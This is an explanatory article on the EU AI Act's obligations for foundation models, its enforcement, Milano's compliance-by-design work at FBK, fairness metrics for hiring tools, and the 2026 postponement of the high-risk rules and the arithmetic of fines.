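| Give firms that build on the model information about its capabilities, limits and data | All except most free, open-source models | Material for its own tests and documentation |
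| Keep technical documentation for regulators | All except most free, open-source models | No direct access, but regulators can check it |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All | A general picture of the sources |
| Adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law | All | Some protection against copyright disputes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack | Only models with systemic risk | A model whose developer has looked for serious dangers |

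Systemic risk here means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while one with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

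The threshold partly answers the industry groups' objection, since developers can estimate their computing fairly well. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A developer can make a model more capable by running it longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training computation that the threshold counts. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold and to designate models below it, and a provider whose model crosses it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

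The signatories got the binding upstream rules they had asked for, but these shift less responsibility to developers than the letter suggests. The Modena company is still the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all of a provider's duties. It may also receive too little information on the most important point, bias in the data. The Act's list of documentation for regulators includes methods for detecting such bias, while the list for downstream firms covers the type and origin of the data and how the developer cleaned it, but does not mention bias. The company may have to argue that bias is one of the "limitations" its supplier must explain.

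The rules are fairly lean for most models, but their certainty is more doubtful. Andrea Loreggia, who signed the letter, was one of four analysts who criticised the Act's drafting three months later. Capacci and colleagues called it a text full of uncertainties and ambiguities, nearly the opposite of what Loreggia and Milano had requested. By 2026 Milano was calling for simpler rules.

The Act also kept codes, but in a different role. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they meet their obligations. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it and Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with the Act, whereas under the governments' 2023 proposal a code would have replaced binding rules. The open letter's signatories cared about this difference.

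### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the original date for high-risk hiring tools. This order helps downstream firms, which need information from their suppliers before they can complete their own documentation. Providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so in December 2026 a company that relies on an older model may still lack that information.

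The Commission's AI Office supervises the model providers, and national authorities supervise most of the systems built on their models. From 2 August 2026 the Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A note later added to *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*, a news item from the AI auditing company BABL AI, describes the rules as enforceable and backed by penalties. This accurately describes the Commission's powers but gives little indication of how strictly it will use them. In early December 2026 the Commission had held the power to fine for four months, and it must give a provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine.

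The Act also gives downstream firms the right to complain to the AI Office about a provider that breaks the rules. The Modena company could complain if its supplier refused to describe the training data, but it would be reporting the company its only product depends on.

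## Compliance by design and simpler rules, 2025 to 2026

When Milano took over the Center for Digital Society, companies already had to comply with a law on AI. Much of what she has said about AI since then concerns how to build systems that comply with the law and how demanding it should be.

### The AI Compliance Mission

In April 2025 Milano led a working session where FBK presented its "AI Compliance Mission" to about 50 of its researchers. According to FBK Magazine's *FBK at work for AI compliant solutions* (2025), she said the mission arose from the need to "translate regulatory and ethical obligations into concrete technical requirements". She wanted FBK to give developers the means to make systems "compliant by design", with the requirements built in from the start.

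The CV-screening company in Modena has little extra work to do if it records the reasons for every ranking from the first day. If it waits until an auditor asks for those records two years later, it must alter a finished product and cannot recover the reasons for rankings it has already made.

The mission covers all seven of the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI, in fields such as job matching, medical imaging and public procurement. Some duties are easier to build into software than others. For example, "no morning shift after a night shift" can become a constraint that a rota solver never breaks. At a follow-up workshop in April 2026, FBK researchers presented work on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. But a proof covers only what the specification contains, so somebody must first define a word like "fair" precisely.

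When nobody can measure a quality precisely, FBK's answer is to measure the effort of achieving it. For example, a developer can work out how much accuracy an explainable model loses or how much computing time it needs, and choose an algorithm accordingly. These figures don't measure whether a rejected applicant understands the explanation.

### From a principle to a correction

In hiring software, for example, the principle is that the tool should not discriminate between men and women. One possible measure is the selection rate, the share of each group that the tool shortlists. If the tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the rates are 0.30 and 0.15, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.5.

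The developer then needs a threshold. The AI Act gives no number, but American federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. With the same 45 places, a shortlist of 25 men and 20 women would just reach 0.8. The developer could try to reach that ratio by removing proxies for sex or penalising unequal rates during training. Setting a lower pass mark for women would be quicker, but could itself be unlawful discrimination.

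The ratio ignores whether the applicants can do the job. Suppose that 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified, and that the tool shortlists only qualified people:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Shortlisted before the correction | 30 (60% of the qualified) | 15 (60% of the qualified) |
| Shortlisted after the correction | 25 (50% of the qualified) | 20 (80% of the qualified) |

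Before the correction, a qualified woman had the same chance of being selected as a qualified man, but afterwards her chance was much better than his. In this case, the tool can equalise selection rates or the chances of qualified people, but not both.

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that the tool shortlists a qualified person and *f* the chance that it shortlists an unqualified one. The group's selection rate is *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in *q* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). In the example this is 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. The gap closes only if the same share of each group is qualified or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool is no better than selecting at random.

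Equal chances for qualified people is not necessarily the better test, because managers who undervalued women may have decided who counted as "qualified". The test would then hide the bias that the selection rates exposed. Neither test covers women who never applied. Which test to use depends on why the groups differ and what the employer owes to each.

As with the evacuation plans, somebody has to make that choice, and Milano does not say who in her published remarks on the mission. In Radiocor's *AI* (2026), Carcaterra, an engineer at Rome's Sapienza university, assigned such choices to society, lawmakers and institutions. Krutský, Němeček and Peleška (2025) recounted in *RAI in Bologna* that specialists at a workshop before the ECAI 2025 conference in Bologna, whose proceedings Milano co-edited, found it very hard to agree on a shared vocabulary for trustworthiness.

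### "Fair despite the data"

Two months before the mission's launch, Milano had set a more ambitious goal of building systems that are "better than us". In FBK's *Women and Girls in Science* (2025), a written summary of a video interview for the International Day of Women and Girls in Science, she said that a web search for "chief executive officer" brings up elegant, middle-aged white men, while "secretary" brings up women in miniskirts. Because models absorb such stereotypes, her centre was working on algorithms that are "fair despite the data".

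Fairness despite the data requires a standard from outside the data. An image search for chief executives could show women in proportion to their actual share of the job, or equal numbers of women and men. Proportional results are accurate but repeat an existing inequality, while equal numbers show a balance that does not exist yet. Either is defensible, depending on whether the user wants statistics or a picture for a careers brochure.

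She also spoke of systems that "decide more fairly", which goes further than supporting human decisions. She said this in conversation and may have been speaking loosely, but the difference matters to job applicants, because a recruiter has a reason to stop overruling a tool that ranks applicants more fairly than the recruiter does.

Milano did not think software alone was enough. She argued for action during education as well as in employment, noting that women make up only 17% of computer engineering graduates in Italy. She also thought that teams with a mix of genders and cultures build better models because they bring more points of view. Such a team might think to test for bias related to parental leave, but it would still need the test to measure that bias.

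### Augmented intelligence and the Trento panel

At the Trento Festival of Economics in May 2025, Milano spoke more hopefully about the relation between people and tools. She said that "augmented intelligence" lets people start from their own intuition and explore creative paths they would otherwise have missed. This idea is broader than decision support because it includes options nobody had yet considered.

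The headline of FBK's *Technology as an ally of innovation?* (2025) mixes this idea with the claim that human consciousness makes the difference. That claim comes from Federico Faggin, the physicist and inventor on the panel. He argued that AI will surpass people at processing data, but that people are worth much more than machines because consciousness gives them understanding and is the source of creative ideas. Milano's quoted remarks do not mention consciousness, and her view does not depend on Faggin's, since a tool can help an architect find a better design whether or not machines have minds.

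To test whether tools augment people, researchers can compare the work of people with the tool, people without it and the tool alone. They should compare groups as well as individuals, because if ten town planners ask the same model for ideas, each may design a better square than before, but the ten squares may look alike. Fabio Ferrari, an AI entrepreneur on the same panel, raised a similar worry about the standardisation of concepts and values, and looked to psychology and anthropology for help.

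### The May 2026 interview

Milano's most direct comments on regulation appeared on 5 May 2026 in FBK Magazine's *FBK and the major AI compliance challenge*, after the follow-up workshop, which brought together more than 100 experts. She said Europe needed to make its AI rules "less burdensome and, above all, simpler for companies", so that firms would adopt new systems widely and become more productive. She also raised the problem that large American technology companies had often preferred to treat penalties, for example over intellectual property, as "a predictable budget item" instead of paying for full compliance. She added, "We are moving toward simplification, but we will need tools."

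These remarks are her clearest on European competitiveness. The programme of a February 2025 event, FBK (2025), lists her on a panel about innovation in Bologna and its region but does not record what she argued. The May interview was friendly. The foundation's own interviewer asked whether its work was an unprecedented national resource, but did not ask which rules she would cut. Her examples of results were an agreement between FBK's cybersecurity centre and a company called Synapsed.ai, and talks with Confartigianato, a federation of small businesses, about ethical guidelines for firms in fields such as advertising and graphics. These examples show interest in compliance help but do not yet show that it works.

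Her case for simpler rules is strongest for small firms. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate that compliance adds between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. If the Modena company has annual sales of €1 million and one product, this would be 2.4% to 4% of its sales. A firm with annual sales of €200 billion and 100 such systems would pay about €4 million at the upper estimate, or 0.002% of its sales.

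The link from simpler rules to wider adoption is weaker. Most uses of AI, such as drafting an advertisement, were never classed as high-risk. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, while the EU was adopting the Act. The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, so they cannot have held firms back directly, although fear of them may have deterred some. The share of companies reporting an effect on profit has stayed flat, which suggests that adoption does not guarantee productivity either. Simpler rules would probably help most in hiring, credit and health care, where buyers also have most reason to want proof that a product is safe.

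Milano also said many studies of AI in schools were still needed. She wanted policy to draw on evidence about how schools use AI and what training and support they need. This request is more modest than her claims about productivity, and easier to defend. Researchers could still collect this evidence before the Act's high-risk duties for education begin.

### What the EU changed in 2026

FBK's magazine reported on 5 May that the EU had already postponed the high-risk rules, but Parliament and the member states did not reach a provisional deal until 7 May (Diritto Bancario, 2026). Parliament voted for the text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for hiring tools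 were due to start.

The dates now in force come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
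| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU did not postpone the original prohibitions, the rules for foundation models or the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

The delay happened mainly because the supporting institutions were late. A company that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for such standards in May 2023. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Part of the burden Milano complained about therefore came from missing guidance, which shorter rules would not have supplied.

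The law also lightens some duties. Employers must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not ensure that it reaches a set level. All small and medium-sized providers, not just the smallest, may now use a simplified quality management system. Machinery moves from the Act's main high-risk regime to the machinery safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. German industry had pressed for this change because manufacturers faced two overlapping sets of rules, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026).

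A new article on bias helps Milano's mission most. Under strict conditions, it lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct discrimination. Previously the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The Modena company could check its rankings by ethnic group if other data were not enough. It would have to delete the records afterwards and could not pass them to other parties, including the developer of the underlying model.

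These changes make the law less burdensome but hardly simpler, and Milano wanted simpler rules "above all". The amended Act has a new category of company, more exceptions and several details that the Commission has yet to write. DLA Piper concluded that the framework was becoming more complex. The legal scholar Raposo, who considers the Act excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thought Brussels had mainly bought time.

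### The case that simplification weakens rights

The delay disadvantages people who face automated decisions. A woman rejected by a hiring tool in early 2027 can still rely on equality and data protection law, but the tool's provider does not yet have to produce the logs, bias checks and documentation that would help her prove discrimination.

The delay could exempt some systems from the high-risk rules, which apply to products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. The maker of a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without complying. By moving the date, the EU gave developers 16 more months to launch products on these terms. Frequent updates will bring many tools under the rules, but a company may avoid improving its product to keep the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities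 must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The EU replies that the amendments do not lower protection. Duties without standards or functioning authorities might have produced paperwork and inconsistent enforcement. The law also adds two prohibitions and makes it easier to look for bias. Providers who claim an exemption from the high-risk category must still register their systems publicly, though with less information.

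This is a reasonable defence of a single postponement, but it is less convincing for products launched during the extra months. Their makers will have had time to prepare and, if the standards arrive, guidance to follow. The EU could have delayed the duties and still required those products to comply eventually.

### Fines as a budget item

Milano's complaint about American companies is partly a claim about arithmetic. The AI Act's maximum fines are the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover. For smaller firms the cap is generally the lower of the two, and the 2026 law extended most of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized business. The table applies the caps to two invented firms:

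| Breach | Maximum fine | Large firm, turnover €200 billion | Small mid-cap, turnover €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €14 billion | €35 million |
| Most other duties, including high-risk ones | €15 million or 3% | €6 billion | €3 million (€15 million before the 2026 law) |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €2 billion | €1 million (€7.5 million before the 2026 law) |

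Even the large firm could not treat a €6 billion fine as a routine expense. If ignoring the rules for its 100 high-risk systems saved it €4 million, the gamble would pay only if the chance of that maximum fine were below about 1 in 1,500. But authorities rarely impose the maximum, and with a fine of €250 million, the gamble would pay at any chance below 1.6%.

Her own example, intellectual property, suits her argument better, because obeying the law can cost far more than paperwork. A company that would have to pay €1 billion for licences saves money by not buying them, even if it is sure to be fined €250 million. France's competition authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 and another €250 million in 2024 in a dispute over payments to news publishers. The 2024 decision also covered Google's use of publishers' content for its chatbot without telling them. The second fine equalled about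 eight hours of its parent company's revenue. The case fits Milano's description, but repeated fines do not prove that managers planned for them, and two fines against one company do not show how often others behave this way.

Simplification does little about this problem. It lowers the cost of complying, which was already trivial for the large firm, but does not increase the fine or the chance of receiving one. Clearer rules could help a little, since a company has less room to dispute them in court. The postponement makes the problem worse, because no authority can fine a company for breaching high-risk duties that have not begun.

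Another part of the 2026 law comes closer to an answer by giving the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over systems that companies build on their own foundation models and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a company defies an order, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the firm with €200 billion in turnover, the maximum is about €27 million a day, or €10 billion over a year. Managers can budget for a single fine more easily than for a charge that continues until they comply.

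Milano did not say which "tools" simplification would need. She may have meant software that measures bias or produces documentation, which her institute builds. Such software could save the Modena company a good deal of work, but it would not persuade a firm that can afford to comply and would rather pay fines. That firm's decision depends on whether the AI Office has enough investigators and is willing to impose large penalties.
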